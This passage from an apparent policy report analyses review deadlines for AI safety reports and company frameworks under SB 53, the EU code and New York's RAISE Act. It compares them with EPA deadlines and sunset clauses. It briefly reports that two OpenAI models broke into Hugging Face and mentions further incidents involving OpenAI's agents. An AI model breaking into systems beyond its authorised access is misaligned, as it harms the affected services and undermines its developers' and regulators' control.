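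The revised text requires another report by 3 May 2029 and then one "at least every ten years". This adds to the 2019 clause, which set no date for any later report, but ten years is a very long interval in AI. Ten years before the 2024 revision, the OECD hadn't yet begun its work on the subject. The OECD can amend the text sooner, as it did in 2023, but the clause doesn't require it to.

### Two institutes without a reporting cycle

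The UK's AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), dated 18 December, describes it as a public overview of two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 models. It had previously shared the results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

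The government called the report "inaugural", which suggests that others will follow. But neither the government nor the institute seems to have set a date for the next one or an interval between reports, and no second edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even on a yearly schedule, it would not be due until 18 December.

The AI Security Institute has kept publishing in another form. During 2026 it posted evaluations of individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks. These evaluations are far more useful than a yearly overview for someone who wants to know about a new model. But, as with event triggers in company frameworks, outsiders can't tell when a result is missing. A yearly list of every model tested would help, even if some results had to stay secret.

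The US counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), doesn't seem to have a regular schedule for reporting. The government created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI publishes individual pieces of work, such as a report in November 2025, but no law appears to require it to report regularly on what it has tested or found.

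Congress didn't create the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists it among centres that have no basis in statute. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would write CAISI into law and has a section headed "Progress report". Draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department 60 days after enactment to establish a similar centre.

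Imposing a reporting duty on CAISI would be easier than carrying it out well. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million and estimated that it would need $26 million a year for even a limited version of its assigned work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that officials had largely bypassed CAISI when they restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI could therefore lack the staff to meet a reporting deadline, as agencies apparently did under the early AI orders. A short yearly list of tests would still cost little, and Congress could ask for that first.

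### Do summit dates keep reports on time?

The good record is probably due to upcoming meetings of ministers. Report writers can't move a summit, and everyone there will notice if the report is late. BISI calls the February 2026 release date "deliberate", and the other dates look deliberate too. The two editions of the International AI Safety Report came out 12 and 13 days before a summit, the UN panel's report 5 days before, and the OECD's 8 days before its ministers met. The OECD had until 22 May under its own rules but finished in time for a meeting on 2 May, so the meeting seems to have mattered more than the deadline.

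The Paris summit of February 2025 is the best evidence against the explanation that a summit's date and audience get work delivered on time. The first International AI Safety Report was ready for the summit, but at least seven of the twenty companies that had promised safety frameworks by the same date have apparently never published one, even though they faced much the same audience.

Scientists who write a report want people to read it, and a summit is their best chance of that. Companies have less reason to publish a framework, because it gives critics something to hold them to. A missing report would also have mattered more than a missing framework, since the summit would have lacked its main scientific document, whereas no session depended on any one of the twenty frameworks. A summit date therefore seems to help people who already want to publish, but does much less to push those who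 would rather not.

A summit is not necessary for a timely review either. Canada's fourth review came out roughly as planned with no international meeting coming up, and a standing team did the work, as at the OECD. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also had secretariats, so their staff may deserve some of the credit that seems to belong to the summits.

A summit date also limits what a report can cover when the work isn't ready. The UN panel could not postpone the first Dialogue in Geneva, so it published a smaller report and called it preliminary. That was probably the right choice, because a partial summary was more useful to the governments there than none. But anyone who scores such reports only by date will miss what was left out to meet the deadline.

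### Whether once a year is enough

The International AI Safety Report kept to its yearly schedule, but in October 2025 its leaders Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single yearly report could keep up with the field. They introduced Key Updates, shorter reports that each cover part of the subject. The first, on capabilities and their risks, appeared on 15 October, 259 days after the report's first edition. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though how well the frameworks worked remained uncertain.

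The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows roughly three to eight times between yearly reports. At the launch, Ressa said that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Governments that rely on the panel's figures until May 2027 will by then be using numbers that are a year old.

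But a yearly cycle is fast enough for some questions. The panel could not yet say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies or how it will affect jobs. Answering those questions takes years of data, so quarterly reports would add little. Agreement also takes time. Governments with very different interests can use these reports partly because a large and varied group of scientists has accepted the wording, and the group would probably agree on less if it had to renegotiate the whole text every quarter.

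Faster publication can't fully solve the problem either. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Quicker reports get findings to readers sooner, but they don't reduce the time researchers need to produce those findings.

Short updates on the fast-moving parts between full reports are therefore a sensible design. Their weakness is that the organisers set no interval for them, so a long gap breaks no promise. Bengio said in November 2025 that the aim was to "continually provide" timely updates, but no further Key Update seems to have appeared in the 305 days between the second edition and 5 December 2026. That is longer than the wait before the first Key Update, and OpenAI released Astra during that time.

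The UN panel could repeat this, because it plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment "as they arise", without set dates. The General Assembly's resolution also calls for the panel to update the Assembly on its work "up to twice a year", which sets a maximum, although a minimum would have been more useful.

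## California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice: yearly reviews required from outside

The largest AI developers now have review deadlines set from outside, much as the UN General Assembly sets a reporting date that the UN panel can't change. A Californian law, an EU code of practice and, from January 2027, a New York law all call for a review of each company's safety framework at least once a year. A company can't lengthen that interval by editing its own document, the way Microsoft did when it changed a six-monthly discussion to a yearly one. But none of the three requires a company to tell the public that a review has taken place, and no authority is known to have checked whether a company met a yearly deadline.

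### What California requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and "review and, as appropriate, update" it at least once per year.

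The words "as appropriate" allow a review that changes nothing, as does "potentially" in OpenAI's voluntary promise. The company doesn't have to publish the review's conclusions or notify the state, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This helps outsiders, since Zhu found that companies often failed to identify such changes in their changelogs. Companies still have some discretion over which changes to publish, because the law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes.

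SB 53 also lets a change take effect before anyone outside the company sees it. In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement eight days before a release. Under SB 53, a company that did the same could wait until 22 days after the release to publish the change.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters because at least one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one arrived or what schedule the company chose. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies disclose the assessments publicly, according to a California Legislature analysis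 of late amendments. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports are public but come out less often.

California's officials also have yearly deadlines. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies, and recommend any changes to the Legislature. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must also produce anonymised reports each year, the first on critical safety incidents and the second on whistleblower complaints. The law sets no penalty for a late state report.

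Only the Attorney General can seek penalties from companies, up to $1 million per violation. The late amendments cut that maximum from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company covered. A company risks a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The law's list of violations does not include missing a yearly review.

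A company still clearly risks a penalty if it misses a review it promised in its framework. OpenAI has promised an assessment at least every 12 months. In the framework it wrote for SB 53 in December 2025, xAI promised to review the framework itself "continuously" and mentioned "annual reviews" only of outside standards. xAI would break the law if it let a year pass without a review, but the Attorney General would have a harder time winning a penalty. He could argue that an unreviewed framework is no longer a "compliant document", but no court seems to have considered that argument. Until one does, a company has a reason to leave a promise of yearly reviews out of its framework.

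Employees would be the most likely to reveal a skipped review. SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A company that falsely claimed to have done a review would also risk a penalty for the false statement, which it could avoid by saying nothing.

### What the EU code adds

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must assess their framework every 12 months, "starting from their placing of the model on the market". They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Google DeepMind's current framework closely follows this wording.

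The earlier trigger may already have applied to OpenAI. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable. The Hugging Face break-in arguably qualifies, and if it does, OpenAI owed an assessment last summer regardless of when its yearly review was due.

The code's review is more demanding than SB 53's. The company must judge whether its framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. It must also list and explain any failures to follow the framework, and plan remedies for those that could recur. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's voluntary review commitments were less specific.

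Companies must send the Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework and any update within five business days of approving it internally. The code does not require them to send the assessment itself, but they must keep records of their key decisions and provide those records on request. Companies publish a summary of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

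Signatories also write a report on each model before release, and must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as its access to tools, have not changed. They can also skip it if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment or predates the code. OpenAI describes this duty more loosely in its Frontier Governance Framework, saying it will "determine whether to update" the report every six months and need not do so if capabilities "have not materially changed". That wording might let OpenAI skip the six-monthly update even after giving an old model powerful new tools. However, the framework is only a public summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, and the full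 version may follow the code more closely.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, far more than California could seek for a single violation. Because the code is voluntary, missing an assessment would not automatically break the Act, but it would weaken the company's claim to comply by following the code.

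It is less certain whether the office can check these assessments closely. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They had also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. One reason to review the rules is that they could soon cover many more models. The Act presumes a model to be among the riskiest if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

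### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's yearly review and 30-day rule almost word for word. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. How California interprets its own text could therefore matter well beyond the state, as *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues.

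New York is stricter in some respects. A developer needs the agreement of a new state office to report on internal use less often than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. From 1 January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the Act. California's Department of Technology must review only the definitions.

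The Act also contains something close to a default trigger. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without one. It must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to check this deadline easily. But New York's firmest deadline applies to a statement of ownership, addresses and contact details, which includes nothing about safety.

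The office can make rules and may consider additional publication requirements, so it could ask each company for a dated note of its yearly review's conclusions without waiting for a new law.

### When OpenAI's first reviews fall due

OpenAI's case shows how hard it is to work out specific deadlines from these duties. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company promises an assessment at least every 12 months "from the Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the EU code.

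| Rule | Start of the first year | First review due | What the public must see if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Nothing |
| EU code | Unclear, between 10 July 2025 and 2 August 2026 | Between 10 July 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Nothing |

SB 53 requires a review "at least once per year" but does not specify when the year starts. OpenAI's deadline is fairly clear because the company chose to count from the day the law took effect. If it had counted from the publication of its framework on 28 May 2026, its deadline would be 28 May 2027.

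OpenAI doesn't define the code's "Effective Date". If it means the date of publication, the first assessment was due on 10 July 2026. If it means the start of the legal duties, the assessment was due on 2 August 2026. If it means the start of enforcement, OpenAI has until 2 August 2027. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an assessment, so under either of the first two readings the score is "cannot be verified".

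The code's wording is also ambiguous, because the 12 months run from the release of "the model" and companies release several. If each release restarted the 12 months, the yearly review would never come due for a company that releases a new flagship model every few months. The more sensible reading is that the release of the first model covered by the code starts a yearly cycle for the whole framework.

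Suppose OpenAI completes a review on 15 December 2026. If it decides that the framework needs no changes, it will have met California's deadline, and the public will still see the version from May. If it approves a material change that day, it must send the new text to the AI Office by 22 December and publish it, with reasons, by 14 January. Outsiders would therefore have good evidence of the review only if it led to a material change.

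### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework 147 days after SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". OpenAI did not say which document had served as its framework under the law until then. Anthropic had also separated its legal compliance document from its main safety policy in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other rules. Anthropic wrote that the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

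The companies have a fair reason for splitting the documents, because a voluntary policy can go beyond current law and use different definitions. A less attractive reason is that under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which encourages it to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document. They didn't have to split the documents to comply. METR (2025) published a template that combines the contents required by SB 53 and the code with additional safety practices, and marks which parts are required and which are additional.

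### What the law secures

In December Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". On this view, the law has made optional reviews mandatory. A less hopeful view is that the law requires a yearly review of only a minimum document and leaves a company's fuller policy voluntary.

Anthropic's conduct supported the second view. The company removed the RSP's unconditional promise to pause 54 days after SB 53 took effect. It did so openly, but the RSP was by then a voluntary policy, and Anthropic could have kept much of its reasoning private.

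The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has nearly the same definition as the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. But only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards, a difference that mattered in the Astra case. In the legal document, OpenAI wrote that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The promised yearly assessment also covers only the legal document, so OpenAI could meet every legal deadline without reviewing the Preparedness Framework.

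The legal minimum is broader than the voluntary policy in other ways. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, although OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". Staff who review one of the two documents each year may well notice problems in the other.

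California's Attorney General might also be able to apply SB 53 to the voluntary policies. The law defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could answer that it has designated another document as its framework, as the law seems to expect. The ban on misleading statements is a safer basis for enforcement because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. A company that lied about reviewing its voluntary policy could face a penalty, even if the law didn't require the review.

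So far the second view fits the facts better. The law now requires some kind of yearly review, which is useful, but companies can still drop their most far-reaching promises.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after more incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No public action is known to concern a late or missing framework assessment.

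California has gone further against OpenAI, but over accusations that do not depend on whether the company reviewed a framework on time. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI as part of an investigation that included the Hugging Face break-in (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports the claim that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive.

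SB 53's first yearly deadlines fall on 1 January 2027, when the California Department of Technology's recommendations on the law's definitions and OpenAI's first assessment are due. The department must send its recommendations to the Legislature in a report, so people will be able to tell if it is late, but OpenAI can complete or skip its assessment without publishing anything.

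## Sunset clauses, default rules and court-enforced deadlines outside AI

The yearly reviews that AI laws require are too new to judge, but other fields have a much longer record. Since the 1970s, the US Congress has given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hundreds of tasks with deadlines. Some deadlines can be enforced by lawsuit, and others trigger harsh rules automatically if the agency is late. Legislators elsewhere have made rules expire unless someone renews them, or have asked for a review without setting any consequence for missing it. How reliably each method gets work done on time seems to depend mostly on who gains if nothing happens.

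### Deadlines with no automatic consequence

In 1990 Congress rewrote much of the Clean Air Act and gave EPA a long list of rules to write, state plans to assess and reports to publish. *Clean Air Act* (2005), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, covered the parts of the law on air quality standards, toxic pollutants and acid rain. Of the 338 tasks with deadlines up to April 2005, EPA had completed 37 on time, or about one in nine, and 256 late. The other 45 were still unfinished. Of the late tasks, 75 were completed within a year of the deadline, but 38 were more than three years late.

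The record was worst for toxic pollutants. A year later GAO reported on that programme alone. Of the 303 tasks that had fallen due, EPA had finished 12 on time and 202 late, and had not finished the other 89 (Government Executive, *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate*, 2006). Mastrodimos (2023) reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, and Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that agencies sometimes never issue the rule.

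The deadlines may still have been useful. EPA eventually completed 87% of the tasks with deadlines in the 2005 count, and GAO believed the deadlines had helped by giving the agency a structure to work within. But according to the same report, EPA had completed 111 of the 114 tasks for which Congress set no deadline, or 97%. The two groups are not alike, since nearly all the work on toxic pollutants had deadlines and much of it was hard. Still, GAO's belief rests more on judgement than on its numbers.

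EPA officials said the delays happened because Congress had given them more tasks than they could do at once, they were busy answering lawsuits over earlier rules, and they spent a long time consulting the people a rule would affect. For one early rule, EPA negotiated with industry groups, a labour union and environmental groups, and finished ten months late. It could probably have met the deadline by consulting less, but the rule might then have been worse or attracted more lawsuits.

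Judging whether deadlines work requires looking at more than dates. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats control over timing as a basic way for Congress, presidents and courts to steer agencies. It examines how long agency actions take, but also which procedures agencies use and how much the public takes part, because an agency in a hurry can save time on both. GAO's count covers only the dates, so it doesn't show whether EPA did the 37 tasks it finished on time any better or worse than the 256 it finished late.

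When an agency misses a plain deadline, the companies its rule would have regulated usually gain. A factory that would have to install filters, for example, avoids that cost until the rule takes effect. Some companies lose because they can't plan. Wu (2025) quotes an appeals court as saying that delay can deprive "regulated entities, their competitors or the public" of rights and economic opportunities. But a company that wants certainty can seldom do much to hurry an agency.

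Most government deadlines for AI are of this kind. The European Commission has faced no penalty for its overdue guidelines on high-risk systems, and US agencies faced none for missing all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The Clean Air Act record suggests that most such work will arrive eventually, often a year or two late. A delay of that length matters even more in AI than in air pollution policy, because the models a rule was written for may be out of use by then.

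### Suing over an overdue review

EPA was even worse at reviewing its old rules than at writing new ones. The Clean Air Act requires it to review its limits for six common air pollutants every five years, and to revise them if necessary. In April 2005 GAO listed all six reviews as overdue. Within eight years of setting each standard for toxic emissions, EPA also had to check whether the remaining pollution was still dangerous. It had finished the first of these checks only that March, and 19 others were overdue.

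A review can also create work for the agency that does it. If EPA tightens one of the six limits, it must then decide which areas fail the new limit and assess every state's plan for meeting it. An overworked agency therefore has a good reason to leave an old limit alone, even if its staff suspect it is too weak.

The limit for lead in air shows how much can depend on an overdue review. EPA set the limit in 1978 and, by 2005, faced a lawsuit for not having reviewed it since 1991. Officials explained that they had turned to other sources of lead, such as drinking water and hazardous waste sites. This was sensible, but it left the old limit in force while scientists learned more about how small amounts of lead affect children. A federal court set a deadline, and in October 2008 EPA finished the review and cut the limit from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 0.15.

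Such lawsuits are possible because several US environmental laws let citizens sue an agency for failing to do something the law gives it no choice about. The court orders the agency to act by a certain date, or approves a schedule the two sides have negotiated, but it doesn't write the rule or judge what it should contain. Officials take the resulting court order much more seriously than an unenforced deadline.

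Agencies don't always obey court-ordered deadlines promptly. A 1976 law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, gave EPA 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, describes how EPA missed the deadline, lost a lawsuit and issued the rules in three stages under court order, the last in July 1982, more than four years late. EPA also missed several of the court's own dates and asked for another two years, arguing that the technical and policy questions were very complex. In *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused. The judge reasoned that by allowing only 18 months, Congress had shown that it did not want the agency to "resolve every conceivable problem before issuing regulations".

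A legislature that sets a short deadline has usually accepted that the first version will be imperfect, so officials can't easily defend lateness by saying they needed more time to do the work well. This argument is weaker if the legislature had no idea how long the work would take, which must often be the case with AI.

A court can also remove obstacles that an agency can't remove itself. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), White House budget officials were still reviewing EPA's draft rules for underground storage tanks after the statutory deadline had passed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that such reviews must end in time for the agency to meet its deadlines.

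The main drawback of these lawsuits is that they let whoever sues set the agency's priorities. In *Land Disposal Restrictions--Phase III* (1995), EPA proposed rules for certain wastes because a settlement with an environmental group and a court ruling required it to. It complained there that the risks, particularly from deep disposal wells, were "very small" and that it could have protected people better by working on something else. EPA had an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible. The suit over lead led to a much stricter limit, whereas this one took up staff time on what may have been a minor problem. A judge who considers only whether the deadline has passed cannot distinguish between the two cases.

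US courts have also sometimes enforced deadlines that agencies set for themselves in regulations, on the principle that an agency must follow its own rules. California's AI law applies a similar idea to companies by penalising them for breaking their own frameworks.

AI policy mostly lacks court-enforced deadlines, since outsiders can't enforce the US executive orders in court and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's law. The EU comes closer, because governments can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law, and the Commission adopted the first set of criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A government that sued over the high-risk AI guidelines might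 win too, but at that pace the rules would probably start before the case had any result.

### The 1984 hazardous waste law

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with EPA. The agency had been years late with the waste rules, its leaders had become involved in a scandal over mismanagement and political favouritism, and lawsuits had helped only slowly. Congress therefore added 72 deadlines to the hazardous waste law. According to Porter (1986), who ran EPA's waste programme, 58 of them fell within two and a half years. Congress attached what lawyers call "hammers" (default triggers in this report's terms) to the most important deadlines. If EPA did not issue its own rule by the date, a rule written by Congress would take effect. Porter described these rules as typically "more draconian" than anything EPA would normally have required.

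The best-known hammer applied to waste that companies put in landfills, ponds or wells. EPA had to set a treatment standard for each type of waste, based on what the best available technology could achieve. Companies could then dispose of waste on or in the land if they had first treated it to that standard. If EPA set no standard for a type of waste by the deadline, the law would ban companies from disposing of it that way, however well they had treated it.

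Before 1984, a chemical company that buried used solvents saved money for as long as EPA was late, so it had every reason to ask for more studies and longer consultations. After 1984, a late rule would have left it with nowhere to put its waste. It couldn't store the solvents while it waited, because the law allowed storage only to collect enough waste for proper treatment, recovery or disposal. The company could still argue for a lenient standard, but it now needed EPA to finish on time. Environmental groups, who had most wanted the rule, could accept the ban. EPA's leaders knew they would be blamed if factories had to close, and anyone in the White House who held up the draft would have shared the blame.

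The U.S. Code sets different consequences for different groups of waste. The table lists them alongside the publication dates in EPA's *Chronology of Rules and Regulations Published in the Federal Register* (2020).

| Wastes | Due | Rule published | If EPA was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 | Ban |
| Liquids with cyanides, metals, PCBs and similar | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 | Ban |
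| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | 17 August 1988 | Mild restrictions |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | 23 June 1989 | Mild restrictions |
| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | 1 June 1990 | Ban |
| Wastes that EPA listed after 1984 | Six months after listing | Late for some | Nothing |

Hill, then a lawyer at EPA, counts all five scheduled rules as on time. Three appeared in the government's official journal between 9 and 24 days after the deadline, but an agency usually issues a rule some time before the journal prints it. EPA (1990) announced the last one on 8 May 1990, the day it was due. The agency had earlier needed more than five years and a series of court orders to carry out an 18-month task.

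Congress set weaker consequences for missing the deadlines for the first and second thirds of the wastes. If a waste in these groups had no standard, a company could still put it in a landfill or pond, provided that the site met the rules for new sites and the company certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. People called this the "soft hammer". EPA's June 1989 rule, *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes*, set standards for some of the wastes due that month and let the soft hammer apply to others. EPA set standards for the leftovers from both groups in the 1990 rule, when the full ban was about to apply. EPA therefore issued a rule by each date, but the rules for the two groups with weaker consequences were incomplete.

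For wastes that EPA listed as hazardous after 1984, the law set a six-month deadline but no automatic consequence for missing it. EPA missed the deadline for some of these wastes. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the agency agreed to a new court-supervised schedule.

The same agency, working under the same law on the same kind of problem, therefore met the deadlines backed by a ban, partly met those with a mild consequence and missed some of those with none. This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, though not a clean one. EPA may have left the most difficult wastes until last. Staff rushing to meet the hard deadlines also had less time for the others, so the hammers may have partly moved delay from one group of wastes to another.

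Other triggers had similar results. Under the 1984 law, businesses that produce small amounts of hazardous waste would have faced tougher handling rules if EPA had not issued its own rules by 31 March 1986. EPA published them a week early. Under an older provision, a state's application to run its own waste programme is approved automatically unless EPA shows within 90 days why it should refuse. Hill reports that EPA had always acted.

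### What the hammer did to the rules themselves

EPA issued the rules on time, but they needed a lot of correction. The agency published corrections to the first rule seven months after issuing it, and also corrected the 1988 and 1990 rules. In 1989 an appeals court ruled that EPA could base its standards on technology instead of health risk, but had not adequately explained its decision to do so. In 1992 the same court rejected part of the 1990 rule. EPA had let companies dilute some wastes until they no longer counted as hazardous, and the court held that this could leave toxic chemicals in them. EPA was still responding to that ruling in 1995.

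Courts often send back rules that agencies spent years writing, so showing that the hurry was to blame would require a comparison with similar rules written without a hammer. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for hazardous waste. Companies had a working standard in 1990 and a corrected one later, and without the hammer they might have had neither until the mid-1990s.

A rule issued on time may still take effect later. EPA could delay the ban on untreated waste by up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment capacity, and it delayed the ban until May 1992 for some of the wastes in the last rule. Before the original dates for a few difficult wastes arrived, EPA also moved them into the last group. These provisions weakened the law a little but probably helped it survive. Congress could keep a severe threat in place because EPA had a lawful way to avoid closing factories that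 had nowhere to send their waste.

The best study of how a hammer changes the work inside an agency concerns food labels. Under a 1990 law, the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules on nutrition labels would become final if it did not issue final rules within two years. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this created a "pressured environment" that pushed the agency to settle key issues. The hammer also gave the agency more power over food companies and other parts of the government, because it wanted strong rules and its opponents could no longer win by stalling. Whether that improved the rules depends on one's view of the agency's plans, since an agency that wanted weak rules could use the same power to get them.

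### Whether a hammer would work for AI

A default trigger, or hammer, works only if everyone believes the legislature will let it take effect. The AI Act had something like one, and it failed. Its high-risk duties would originally have started whether or not the standards and guidelines were ready, but companies pressed legislators for a postponement and got it. In 1984, by contrast, Congress wrote the threat because it distrusted the agency.

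The waste law also had an easier subject. EPA knew which wastes it had to deal with, and methods such as incineration already existed, so it mainly had to decide how clean the treated waste had to be. There is no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model is safe. A ban on releasing any new model until an agency had written a standard would press the agency to act, but it might also produce a hurried standard that measures the wrong thing. Companies can also move a model's release to another country much more easily than they can move a landfill.

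The food-labelling design seems to fit better. If an agency must first publish a proposal, which becomes final when the deadline passes, companies get a text that the agency has considered and they have had a chance to criticise. Under such a rule, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI would have taken effect on a known date.

The soft hammer shows the risk of a mild default. Suppose a law applies an industry standard whenever the agency has issued none. This ensures that some rule exists, but companies that prefer their own standard still gain from the agency's failure, as they did when there was no default. They will want the agency to finish only if they like the default less than the rule they expect.

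### Sunset clauses and surveillance powers

A sunset clause is also a kind of default, in which the rule or power expires unless it is renewed. The best-known American case is the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators new surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. Congress made 16 of its provisions expire at the end of 2005 so that a later Congress would have to reconsider them in a calmer mood.

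Congress did consider the expiring surveillance powers, usually at the last moment. It extended them twice, by about five weeks each, and in March 2006 made 14 of them permanent. The other two stayed temporary, as did a third added in 2004. These three let investigators demand business records, follow a suspect from phone to phone, and watch a suspected foreign terrorist who had no known link to any group. Presidents signed the renewals of March 2006, February 2010 and May 2011 one day before the powers would have lapsed. Several of the other extensions lasted three months or less, which left legislators hardly any time for a review before the next deadline.

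So the clause forced legislators to vote on the powers but did little to make them examine them. Legislators voting on the last day had to either renew a power unchanged or risk blame if an attack followed its expiry, and most chose to renew. The intelligence agencies wanted the powers and could argue for them at short notice, while much of what their critics needed to know was secret.

The clause had a much larger effect in 2015. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a government contractor, had revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Because the power was about to expire, the programme's supporters needed new votes to keep it, whereas a permanent law would have required its opponents to find the votes to end it. The powers lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress restored them in a law that ended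 the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, although investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier.

The sunset clause therefore seems to have mattered most once outsiders had new information. This is some reason to expect sunset clauses to work better in AI, where new evidence about models arrives constantly, and some reason to combine them with disclosure duties. A renewal vote on a rule that produces confidential results, such as California's summaries of risks from internal use, might go much as the early PATRIOT Act votes did.

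### A rule to end unreviewed rules

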